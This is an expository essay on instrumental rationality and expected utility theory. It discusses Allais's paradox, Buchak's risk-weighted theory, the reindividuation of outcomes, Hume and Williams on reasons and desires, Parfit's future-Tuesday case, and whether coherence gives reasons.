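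Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century philosopher whom Sen quotes, showed why this is difficult. An egoist asks why I should sacrifice my own happiness for someone else's greater happiness. Sidgwick replied that we can equally ask why I should sacrifice a pleasure now for a greater one in the future. An egoist who thinks it rational to go to the dentist accepts that I should care about feelings I am not having now. The egoist must then explain why I should care about my own future feelings but not about anyone else's. There may be a good answer, perhaps that my future self is specially connected to me, but we can't get it from the axioms of utility theory.

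Schmidtz argues that even people who start out caring only about themselves have reason to start caring about others. If I care about nothing beyond my own survival, I have little to survive for. Caring about other people gives me more to live for and makes me more likely to have a valued place in a community. I may begin for selfish reasons, as someone might try to acquire a taste for vegetables for the sake of their health. But I gain something new to live for only if I come to care about other people for their own sake.

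He allows that this reasoning may not apply to someone who is struggling to stay alive and can't take on other concerns. It also depends on what human beings are like, so it wouldn't persuade an agent whose ends never change. People who already care about others don't need the argument in order to act rationally. Their concern already gives them ends, which they can pursue as sensibly as anyone else.

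## Is expected utility theory only about means to ends?

A utility function can represent generous ends as easily as selfish ones, so many theorists treat expected utility theory as the mathematics of instrumental rationality. On this reading, the agent supplies the ends and the theory only covers how to pursue them when results are uncertain. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, says that decision theorists find this so obvious that they rarely argue for it. James Joyce, for example, opens a book on the subject by saying that its goal is a general standard for the reasoning people use to choose means to the ends they desire.

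In *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, Hampton (1994) associates this reading with the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that reason's only role is instrumental. The reading is attractive because, if utility measures how well each outcome would serve a person's ends, picking the option with the highest expected utility looks like a natural way to extend the instrumental principle to risky choices.

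Followers of Hume particularly need an extension like this. If we can't use reason to criticise ends, nearly all standards of rationality must come from a theory of how to pursue them. James Dreier, who defends a Humean view, hopes that the consistency requirements of decision theory can provide those standards without any judgement about which ends are sound.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference is ever irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations are irrational, either because the means don't fit the ends or because the preferences are inconsistent. For example, if you want to get to work early, know that the train is faster than the bus, and don't otherwise care how you travel, it is irrational to prefer the bus. Preferring A to B, B to C and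 C to A is inconsistent.

Hampton objects to Gauthier's reading because she thinks the axioms constrain preferences in ways that no means-end principle does. She contrasts his reading with one she finds in Savage, on which the theory is a formal account of reasoning and isn't about means and ends. If she is right, someone could break an axiom and still be perfectly good at getting what they want. The best-known test case comes from the economist Maurice Allais.

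### Allais's two choices

In 1953 Allais described two choices between lotteries. In the version below, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the first choice is between A and B.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | nothing | $5 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |

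Many people choose B, the certain million. The second choice is between C and D, and here most people choose C, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices look sensible, but no utility function for money fits them. If B has a higher expected utility than A, then

u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.01 × u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides gives

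0.11 × u($1m) > 0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0)

If C has a higher expected utility than D, then

0.10 × u($5m) + 0.90 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1m) + 0.89 × u($0)

Subtracting 0.89 × u($0) from both sides gives

0.10 × u($5m) + 0.01 × u($0) > 0.11 × u($1m)

This is the opposite of what the first choice required. If we assign a utility of 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning $1 million, the first choice implies that the utility of $5 million is below 1.1, and the second implies that it is above 1.1.

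The problem comes from the independence axiom. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so by that axiom they shouldn't affect either choice. The other eleven tickets pay the same in A as in C, and the same in B as in D. Someone who prefers B to A should therefore prefer D to C.

Allais meant these choices as an argument about how it is rational to choose, though researchers have often treated them as evidence about how people behave. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, find in his work two reasons for the choices. The first is that certainty is a good reason to take a large prize, whereas C and D have nearly equal chances of giving nothing and very different prizes. The second is that the 1% chance of getting nothing matters more in A, where it is the only such chance, than in C, where it is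 added to an 89% chance of getting nothing.

It is hard to say what means-end mistake the chooser is making. Suppose she wants only money, and one draw settles both choices. With B and C, she gets $6 million on ten of the tickets and $1 million on the other 90. The theory allows her to choose A and C, which would pay $10 million on the same ten tickets but nothing on ticket 100. It also allows B and D, which would pay $2 million on eleven tickets and $1 million on the rest. Neither alternative pays at least as much as hers on every ticket, so we can't say she has simply thrown money away.

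### Risk and the pursuit of ends

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) gives a theory on which Allais's chooser can be instrumentally rational. Expected utility theory uses only two things about an agent, the probabilities of the outcomes and their utilities. Buchak adds a third, which is how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is

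value = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives a 50% chance of an improvement only a quarter of the weight of a certain one. When there are more than two outcomes, we start with the worst and add each further improvement, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that much.

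Suppose r(p) = p², and nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The certain million in B is worth 1. A gives a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901, slightly less than B. In the second choice, C is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 and D is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121. The agent picks B and C, as Allais's chooser does.

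Buchak thinks that this agent cares about outcomes and doesn't value safety as a separate end. On her view, r describes how the agent goes about getting the outcomes she wants. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) supports this with the example of a Cookie Monster who wants only cookies and likes every cookie equally. Suppose he can give up 40 cookies for a coin toss that yields 100 or nothing. The toss yields 50 on average, but his desire for cookies doesn't seem to settle whether he should take it. It would be strange to give up 99 cookies for the same toss, so some attitudes to risk may be too extreme. Instrumental rationality seems to permit any attitude between the extremes.

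A defender of expected utility theory can represent a Cookie Monster who keeps his 40 cookies by saying that each extra cookie adds less utility. That is fine if utility is only an index of preference, but if utility is supposed to be the strength of his desires, the claim is false, because he likes the hundredth cookie as much as the first. The reply also doesn't work for Allais's chooser, because no assignment of utilities to amounts of money fits both of that chooser's preferences.

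### Are gambles among the agent's ends?

A critic of Allais's chooser has to decide whether the chooser's attitudes to gambles count as ends in their own right, or only her attitudes to outcomes do. *Advice for the Steady* and *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* both argue that the instrumental case for expected utility theory fails either way.

If attitudes to gambles count as ends, someone who takes the certain million because she wants certainty is getting what she wants. But then instrumental rationality can't support even much weaker principles. A person might want certainty so much that she prefers a safe option to a gamble that would turn out better whatever happened. Or suppose I toss a coin to decide which of two friends gets some sweets, and I could add extra sweets, at no cost to me, if the friend on my left wins. I might refuse because I want both friends to have a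 chance at an equally good prize. In both cases the agent turns down an option that is at least as good in every state and better in some. Almost every decision theorist, including Buchak, thinks this is irrational.

If only attitudes to outcomes count, we can explain why it is irrational to make a choice that gets you less of what you want and gains you nothing that counts as an end. But on that view the Cookie Monster is permitted either to keep his cookies or to gamble with them, and it is unclear why the chooser in Allais's example is not also permitted to have her preferences.

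Suppose a woman called Frieda prefers B to A and C to D. In 1988, Peter Hammond tried to show what is wrong with these preferences by spreading the choice over time. Before she chooses, Frieda learns whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it isn't, she faces the same choice in both problems, between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she takes the million, then in the second problem she has followed plan D, although she preferred C at the start.

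Hammond's argument relies on two requirements. Frieda must always choose what she prefers among the gambles still open to her, and she must end up with the plan she would have chosen at the start. Given some technical assumptions, only an expected utility maximiser can always do both. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* replies that the requirements depend on different views about Frieda's ends, and that neither view gives her a reason to meet both. If her ends are set by her preferences among the gambles still open, she does well by taking the million, and her earlier plan is no longer relevant. If they are set by her preferences among the original gambles, she should stick to C and turn the million down.

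The argument also has a sure-loss version, in which Frieda pays a small fee at the start to bind herself to C. This looks like a failure at means, because she could have had C for free by sticking to her plan. But she could avoid the loss by sticking to the plan, without giving up her preferences about the original lotteries. Her later preference for the safe million is an obstacle to this only if attitudes to gambles are ends, and on that assumption even the weaker principles fail.

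Thoma's thesis concludes that the core requirements of decision theory hold only for agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations. Many people want this. An investor, for example, may not want the order in which she hears the news to affect her attitude to a risk. But someone who lacks this desire isn't failing to pursue the ends they have.

Hampton's objection holds whether Allais's chooser wants certainty for its own sake or wants only money. In the first case, her choices are irrational under expected utility theory only if certainty doesn't count as an end. In the second, the theory rules out a way of pursuing money that no means-end principle rules out.

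### Must an agent rank everything?

Completeness is even harder to derive from a means-end principle. The person from Germany who has no preference between living in Nebraska and living in Wyoming need not like the two equally. If they did, an extra $100 for moving to Wyoming should make them prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. Perhaps one state has better work and the other has better scenery, and the person's ends don't determine how to trade one off against the other. A means-end principle can require them to find out more about both places, but not to form a preference that their ends don't support.

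In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood treats axioms such as transitivity and independence as coherence axioms, which anyone whose preferences maximise expected utility must satisfy. He calls completeness a structure axiom. A theorist needs it to prove that an agent has a utility function, but a realist can say that an agent's desires have measurable strengths even if she hasn't ranked everything.

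Constructivists can't say this, because they defend expected utility by defending its axioms. Completeness is one of those axioms, so they have to explain why a rational person must have an opinion about Nebraska and Wyoming. One response is to require only that the person's existing preferences *could* be part of a complete and coherent ranking. The person is then represented by a set of utility functions instead of just one, and where these functions rank options differently, the theory doesn't determine which option to choose.

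Sergio Tenenbaum thinks such repairs start from a mistaken view of ends and means. In *Rational Powers in Action II*, he argues that our ends and means are mostly things we do over time, such as baking a cake or writing a book. For example, I am making the batter because I am making a cake. Decision theorists replace the pursuit of an end with a ranking at a moment, and the action with a choice at a moment.

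One of Tenenbaum's examples is a subway ride to work, on which he daydreams until he arrives. At any moment he could have graded a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat. If any of these had a higher utility, he fell short of the theory's ideal by not choosing it. Decision theorists can reply that people have limited attention and should follow rules of thumb. But Tenenbaum doesn't think he fell short at all, because he was riding the subway to get to work and did that perfectly well.

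His ends are also vague. He wants to read novels and to do his job properly, but he has no view about whether a life with 3,182 novels and barely adequate work is better than one with 3,181 novels and slightly better work. He thinks a theory of instrumental rationality shouldn't tell people what to care about, and that requiring them to have such a view does that.

The example of the novels is a strong objection to completeness, but the subway ride is less decisive. A decision theorist could include the pleasure of daydreaming, and the effort of considering alternatives, in the outcomes. The theory also works best for decisions such as how much insurance to buy, where the agent has a few options at a definite time and cares about comparing them. Still, Tenenbaum gives an example of instrumental rationality that doesn't start from a ranking, which is a problem for anyone who thinks expected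 utility theory covers all of instrumental rationality.

### How finely should we describe outcomes?

Defenders of the axioms usually reply to apparent counterexamples by describing the outcomes in more detail. In an example of Broome's, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go to the mountains. His preferences are circular, though his reasons make sense.

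The circle disappears if we split "home" into two outcomes, "home, without being a coward" and "home, as a coward". Maurice then has an ordinary ranking:

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home with cowardice

But this works for every circle of preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. We can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and put the first at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom. If we may always do this, nobody can violate transitivity.

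In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) gives an example in which reindividuating outcomes seems absurd. Herb is buying shares, and his only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes it when the alternative is Renault. Counting "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" as different outcomes removes the circle, but it doesn't seem to make Herb any more sensible.

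We can make the same move with Allais's choices. If getting nothing from A would bring regret or disappointment, it is a different outcome from getting nothing from C, and no contradiction follows. Mongin and Baccelli object that this saves the theory only in a trivial sense, because the theory then allows the two choices without explaining them. They also point out that if we add disappointment to one outcome, we should add it wherever it belongs. For example, someone who wins $1 million from A may be disappointed not to get $5 million.

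Another of their arguments treats A and C as draws in two stages. Each gives an 11% chance of reaching a second draw, which pays $5 million with a probability of 10/11 and otherwise nothing. If the agent doesn't reach the second draw, A pays $1 million and C pays nothing. Losing the second draw means missing out on $5 million in both cases, so why should it be disappointing in A but not in C? This is a good objection to the disappointment explanation. Regret may fit better, because someone who gets nothing from A knows that B would have paid $1 million, while someone who gets nothing from C may not know what D would have paid. But a person who cares only about money could also make Allais's choices, and we can't remove that person's inconsistency by attributing to them a feeling they don't have.

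### Broome's requirements of indifference

Broome argues that transitivity becomes empty without a rule about which differences between outcomes can matter. One version of the rule counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other version lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but requires a rational agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Maurice may care whether he is being a coward, if staying at home really would be cowardly. Herb would have to be indifferent between "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen", which would make his preferences circular again.

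But a requirement of indifference means there is something a person can't rationally care about. A moderate Humean can't accept this, because she thinks no single preference is irrational. As Mamou (2018) presents Broome's conclusion in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, the moderate Humean must either admit that reason puts no limits on the preferences people act on or stop being a Humean.

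It is hard to say which differences make two outcomes distinct. Filipović imagines Maurice staying home to watch a documentary about mountains, and feeling silly about it after refusing to visit any. If feeling silly is enough to make staying home a different outcome, it is unclear why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen isn't enough too. If feeling silly isn't enough, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him. Broome's answer depends on whether the difference changes how good the outcome is, so his rule needs a theory of what is good as well as a theory of consistency.

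Sen reached a related conclusion from the way people choose from different menus. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, discuss two of his examples:

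- A guest takes a pear from a tray that holds several pears and one apple. If there had been a second apple, the guest would have taken an apple, but it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind.
- A man asks a woman he has just met to have coffee with him, and she accepts. He adds that they could smoke marijuana instead, and she decides to go home.

Both people break a basic rule of consistent choice. If you choose one option over another from a small menu, you shouldn't switch to the other just because the menu gets longer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the two people break the rule for different reasons. The guest cares about the menu itself, because an apple is only "the last apple" when there are no others. The woman cares about what the man is like, and the longer menu gives her information about him.

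Bhattacharyya and colleagues show how to restore consistency formally by counting an apple taken from one tray and an apple taken from another as the same option only if they are alike in the features that matter. They add that this doesn't answer Sen, because we have to know what the guest is trying to do before we can say which features matter. This is a bigger problem for behaviourists than for Humeans, since a Humean can ask the guest about his motives as long as she doesn't judge them.

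### Can the agent's own concerns settle the matter?

Dreier tries to avoid that judgement by testing Maurice's preferences against one another. If Maurice's new ranking is genuine, he must prefer "home, without being a coward" to mountaineering. He can never act on this preference, because whenever he could go mountaineering, he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. But he can imagine the choice without the cowardice. If he would then rather stay at home, his preferences are transitive. If not, they are intransitive even when the options are described in more detail, and he is irrational. Transitivity can therefore rule out some preferences without anyone having to decide whether cowardice is worth caring about.

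This test is ingenious, but Herb can pass it. He likes the idea of buying Fiat instead of Renault, so he may well say that he ranks it above buying Volkswagen. Anyone with circular preferences can pass if they also have the right imaginary preferences. Mamou gives the opposite kind of counterexample, a woman called Mauricette. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her reasons seem as good as Maurice's, though she needn't prefer home to mountaineering in any imagined case. Dreier could reply that her test should be about Rome, because that is what her special concern is about. Mamou allows for this, but thinks we would then have to test every such comparison, and would still lack an account of what the agent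 is really choosing between.

Mamou's own solution is to assume from the start that the description includes everything that matters to the agent. Agents can't then defend their preferences by adding details. Filipović replies that Herb cares which shares are on offer, so his complete description would include that too. He thinks all such solutions face a dilemma. If the agent's own concerns determine what counts as a different outcome, almost any preferences are acceptable. If something else determines it, we need a further theory of what it is rational to care about. He suggests that we stop looking for finer descriptions and accept that transitivity is a requirement only in some areas of life.

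The Humean has a better answer in Herb's case than this dilemma suggests. Herb says his only objective is a higher return. Whether Fiat appears next to Renault or Volkswagen makes no difference to what its shares will earn, so we can criticise him for pursuing his own end badly. If he does care about the pairings for their own sake, he is very odd, but he isn't failing to get what he wants.

But this answer reverses the theory's intended order. We found Herb's mistake by asking what he wanted, and then checking whether his preferences served it. The circle in his preferences, like the one in Maurice's, was a sign that something might be wrong, but we couldn't tell from the circle alone which of them had made a mistake. So a Humean can use transitivity as a test without judging anyone's ends, as long as she doesn't require it of people whose ends she doesn't yet know.

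### The charge of emptiness

If we can always add details until an agent's preferences are consistent, we can always say that the agent maximised utility. Critics have long complained that the theory therefore explains nothing. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Adrian Piper makes this point about unconscious desires. For any self-destructive act, a theorist can find an unconscious desire that it satisfied, because there are no firm limits on what these desires are or when we may appeal to them.

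*Altruism and morality* (2025), an essay in *Frontiers in Behavioral Economics* about the work of the economist Herbert Gintis, makes a recent version of the complaint. It argues that no evidence could refute the claim that people maximise utility. If someone in an experiment takes $4 instead of $5, an economist can say that they enjoy losing or like to see others win. If they order steak one day and fish the next, the economist can say that they may have seen an alarming report about beef. Economists have applied the same analysis to rats and even bacteria, and the essay says that it could also cover robots. It concludes that an analysis this general tells us very little about human motives. The testable predictions of economists such as Gary Becker come from extra assumptions about what people want.

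The essay is right that the extra assumptions matter, but the theory still has content once we make them. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment with tokens, a few participants made choices that fit no ranking on which more points are better. The choices people make between Allais's lotteries likewise refute the claim that people maximise the expected utility of money. An economist can respond to either result by adding to the list of things people care about, but the response has content only if it leads to new predictions. For example, if regret explains the choices between Allais's lotteries, we might expect people to choose differently when they will never find out what the other lottery paid.

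The charge is more serious when the theory is supposed to tell people how to choose. Someone who wants advice needs to know whether the detail added by a redescription is a good reason for the choice, and new data can't settle that. The theory can't settle it either, so the advice depends on an account of the person's ends from outside the theory.

*Altruism and morality* also argues that utility maximisation is incompatible with real altruism, because a person who gains utility by helping others is still serving themselves. This again treats utility as a benefit to the person who has it. It also conflicts with the essay's main complaint. If a utility function fits any behaviour and doesn't describe motives, then maximising one can't show that a donor is selfish.

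## Can ends themselves be irrational?

Expected utility theory doesn't settle whether Maurice should care about being a coward, so anyone who wants to criticise a person's ends needs another theory. Some of these theories describe what moves people, while others describe what people have reason to want. The two kinds are easy to confuse because they often share a name.

| | What moves people | What there is reason to want |
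| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonism | People ultimately want only pleasure and the avoidance of pain | Only pleasure and the avoidance of pain are worth wanting for their own sake |
| Egoism | People ultimately want only their own good | Each person has reason to pursue only their own good |
| Humean theory | Nothing moves a person without a desire | What a person has reason to do depends on what that person desires |

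A theory about what motivates people doesn't imply the matching theory about what they have reason to want. If psychologists found that everyone ultimately wants only pleasure, knowledge might still be worth wanting for its own sake, and people would be failing to want it that way. Likewise, someone who thinks only pleasure is worth wanting can regret that people also want fame. To get from motives to reasons, philosophers usually add a premise, such as the claim that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it.

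### Hume on reason and desire

In *Of the will and direct passions*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason alone can never move anyone to act. By "reason" he meant the ability to discover truths, either about abstract relations, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects. Arithmetic doesn't influence action by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Knowledge of causes doesn't move us by itself either, because if we care about neither the cause nor the effect, we have no use for knowing that one leads to the other.

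Hume concluded that reason can't resist a desire. Only an opposing impulse could do that, and if reason could produce one, it could also move us on its own, which he denied. This is why he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He suggested that people think they feel reason struggling against passion because some desires, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

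So far this is only a theory of motives, and it allows for motives other than self-interest. Hume says that when someone injures him, he often wants that person punished regardless of any pleasure or advantage to himself. Like Butler, he thought people want many things besides their own pleasure.

Hume argued that reason can't condemn a desire. He thought that only something that represents the world can be contrary to reason, because only such a thing can be false, and that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world. His anger, he wrote, no more refers to anything else than his being thirsty or "more than five foot high". We can call a passion unreasonable if it rests on a false belief about what exists or about what leads to what, but strictly speaking the fault is in the belief. Without such a mistake, he saw nothing unreasonable in preferring "the destruction of the whole world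 to the scratching of my finger", or in choosing his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease.

This second argument is weaker than the first. Anger does seem to be about something, since people are usually angry with someone over something that person did. The larger problem is the assumption that reason deals only with truth and falsity. Derek Parfit, a well-known recent critic of Humean views, replied that there are reasons for acting as well as for believing. On his view, even though a desire can't be false, it can be irrational because it gives us no good reason to act on it.

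Hume's argument also implies that people who fail to take the necessary means to their ends need not be unreasonable, a conclusion most Humeans don't want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes Broome's case of a hotel guest who knows that the building is on fire and that the only way out is through the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, so by Hume's standard he has done nothing unreasonable, even though this is a clear failure of instrumental rationality.

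Many philosophers therefore read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason. Most modern Humeans are less radical and hold the desire-based theory of reasons. They can criticise both the guest and someone who ruins himself for a stranger's comfort when he most wants to be rich.

### Williams on reasons and motives

In 1979, Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument for connecting reasons to motives. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, he held that a person can have a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of that person's existing motivations, a view philosophers call internalism. The argument is that if I have a reason to do something, I must be able to come to do it by thinking the matter through, and such thinking can't produce a new intention unless it starts from something I already care about.

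Williams thought that people can want to do something they have no reason to do. The person who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink what is in the glass, because it wouldn't satisfy the desire for a gin and tonic. But Williams also accepted that some people have no reason to behave well. In one of his later examples, a man treats his wife badly, and nothing he cares about would lead him to stop, however carefully he thought about it. Williams was willing to call this man selfish and brutal, but not to say that he had a reason to treat her better.

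Externalists agree that people must be able to act on their reasons, but deny that deliberation has to start from an existing desire. Evidence can persuade me of something I had no wish to believe, because I am able to respond to evidence. In the same way, the husband might gain a new motive by thinking about his wife's unhappiness. Williams could reply that if this worked, the husband must have had some sympathy for her all along. But if the ability to respond to a reason counts as an existing motive, internalism rules out very little, because an externalist can say that everyone with that ability has the reason.

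Even if Williams's internalism is right and there are no reasons without motives, some motives could still give no reasons. The desire-based theory therefore needs the further claim that desires do give reasons. Its defenders often point to cases like dancing, which some people love and others hate. This seems to be why some have a reason to go to a dance and others don't. Parfit thought that a person's reason is usually a feature of what they want, not the desire itself. My reason for reading a book may be that it is witty, even though I might have no reason to read it if I didn't care for wit.

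### The man who didn't care about Tuesdays

Parfit's most famous example is a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that "Tuesday" is just a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit argues that his preference is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains.

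The example is a problem for Humeans because the man has made no mistake about the facts, and his preferences when he plans his week are consistent. Parfit objected to drawing an arbitrary line between equally bad pains. He made the same objection to someone who cares greatly about strangers less than a mile from his home and very little about strangers just beyond that. He was not condemning unusual tastes, and thought it wasn't irrational to love cold showers, to hate the sound of squeaking chalk, or to want there to be parsley on the moon because one likes the idea.

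A Humean could say that nobody who knew all the facts and was thinking clearly would be indifferent to future Tuesdays. Parfit replied that if this is true by definition, the Humean has built a judgment about which desires are irrational into the words "thinking clearly". If it is a prediction, it might be false, and a theory of rationality should still explain what would be wrong with such a person.

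Another reply is that the man should take his future desires into account. On Tuesday he will badly want not to be in pain, and Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a version of the maximising view on which a rational agent satisfies as many desires as possible over a whole lifetime. On this version his choice is irrational, and we don't have to judge any single desire to say so. But he would have to act now for the sake of desires he doesn't have yet, which raises Sidgwick's question again of why he should count his own future desires and not other people's. This version also wouldn't make the choice irrational for a man who was still indifferent to the pain when Tuesday came.

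Sharon Street defends future-Tuesday indifference by arguing that it looks much less irrational when we imagine it in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two ways she imagines it. If the man's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's version, he plots on Monday to make sure that the operation goes ahead, then tries to get out of it on Tuesday. It is almost as if someone else took over his body once a week, so we may be reacting to how he treats this other person rather than to any irrationality.

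Street also describes a man called Indy, who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Perhaps because of a strange evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might from the pain of hot coals, and hardly suffers from it. It seems quite sensible for him to book his operations for Tuesdays.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* objects that Indy doesn't really care what day it is. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. To find out whether he is indifferent to Tuesdays as such, the paper proposes offering him a choice between two sessions on a machine that controls his experiences. The Tuesday session would make him suffer intensely, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday so that he couldn't detach himself, while the Wednesday session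 would cause only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks sensible.

This is a good objection to the claim that future-Tuesday indifference is reasonable once we understand it. But a Humean doesn't have to find Indy's choice sensible. She can say that a man who chose the Tuesday session would be what Street calls an "ideally coherent eccentric", someone whose concerns are consistent but so unlike ours that we can't share them. She and Parfit would then agree about the man's psychology and disagree only about whether he has a reason to choose the milder pain. She can deny that he does, though most people find this denial very hard to believe.

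### Can the instrumental principle stand alone?

Christine Korsgaard argues that Humeans can't explain why we should take the means to our ends unless they say more about ends. In one example, a man needs a course of injections now to live past fifty, but refuses because he has a horror of needles. If his ends are just whatever he wants most at the moment, then his end is to avoid the needle, and refusing achieves it. We can say that he is failing to take the means to his end only if a long life has some claim on him even when he is too frightened to want it most.

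Korsgaard's own explanation is that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end". A person who wills an end gives himself a law, and if he then lets fear or laziness stop him, he breaks it. She adds that someone who always gave in to such feelings would never really will anything, and would be a succession of desires rather than an agent. She also thinks willing an end involves seeing a reason to pursue it. If so, nobody could follow the instrumental principle without some view about which ends are worth pursuing.

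A Humean can accept that intending to do something is more than wanting to do it, without accepting that intending involves seeing a reason to do it. The man who decides to have an affair against his better judgement may see nothing good about it, but he still fails to carry out his plan if he never contacts the other person. The warning about losing one's agency also applies only to people who constantly fail in this way. As the encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality points out, it gives no reason to avoid a single lapse.

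James Dreier offers Humeans a more ambitious reply, based on a story by Lewis Carroll. A tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, that if the others are true then so is the conclusion, but the tortoise still won't draw it. More premises don't help, because he isn't willing to draw conclusions from them. Dreier compares the tortoise to someone who never takes the means to any of his ends. Giving this person the extra end of being instrumentally rational would be useless, because he wouldn't take the means to that one either. Dreier concludes that nobody can respond to reasons at all without accepting instrumental rationality, which gives it a status that no other principle has.

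Dreier shows that instrumental rationality isn't just another end that a person might lack. But his further conclusion, that all ultimate reasons are instrumental, doesn't follow. A person may need to be able to connect means with ends to act on any reason, but that ability doesn't determine what reasons the person has. Similarly, a reader needs to know the alphabet to follow any argument in a book, but knowing it doesn't determine which arguments are good.

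In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick held that instrumental rationality belongs to every theory of rationality but isn't the whole of it. Kantians and Humeans disagree about what else reason requires, but they all accept that it requires instrumental rationality. Nozick therefore treated instrumental rationality as the default, which everyone can take for granted. Any further requirement needs a defence, though this doesn't show that there are none.

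The entry on instrumental rationality lists Nozick among those who think there must be another kind of rationality, and it gives an argument for that view. If the only truth about reasons were that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means, nobody would have a reason to do anything, because nobody would have a reason to pursue any end in the first place. A Humean can supply those reasons by saying that people have reason to pursue whatever they most want. But this is a theory of ends, though a very permissive one, and the instrumental principle doesn't imply it.

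### Does coherence give reasons?

Coherence may not determine which ends we should have, and Niko Kolodny's "Why Be Rational?" (2005) also questions whether everyone has a reason to be coherent. Substantive rationality needs no such reason, because it means doing what we have most reason to do, and it makes no sense to ask what reason we have to do that. But structural rationality requires only that our attitudes fit together, so we can ask why we should make them fit. If the madman who intends to start a nuclear war couldn't bring himself to press the button, he would be less coherent, but it is hard to see what reason he would have to regret it.

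The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality describes several attempts to derive a reason to be coherent from something else that matters. Michael Bratman says that people need coherence to govern their own lives, and other philosophers say that we need it to be intelligible to others. These proposals give us good reasons to be coherent in general, but they are less convincing as reasons to be coherent on each particular occasion, since a person can govern their life well enough despite a few inconsistencies.

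Jonathan Way's proposal deals better with particular occasions. An intention uses up attention, because we track our progress and look for ways to carry it out, and this effort is wasted if we won't take a step we believe is necessary. But the waste is sometimes tiny, and in the madman's case it is welcome. Coherence arguments, according to which incoherent agents can be led into sure losses, have a similar limitation. They give a practical reason only to someone who might face the trades that produce the loss.

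Some defenders of structural rationality say we should avoid incoherence for its own sake, as we should avoid cruelty. Kolodny thinks caring about coherence in this way is fetishistic, since we normally give up a belief because of the evidence against it, not to make our beliefs more coherent. Alex Worsnip has a better answer. He thinks coherence matters for how we deliberate, because it gives us reason to treat some combinations of attitudes as off-limits. Someone deciding about medical school can consider taking the entrance exam or giving up on the idea, but they shouldn't consider planning to go while believing that the exam is compulsory and not intending to take it.

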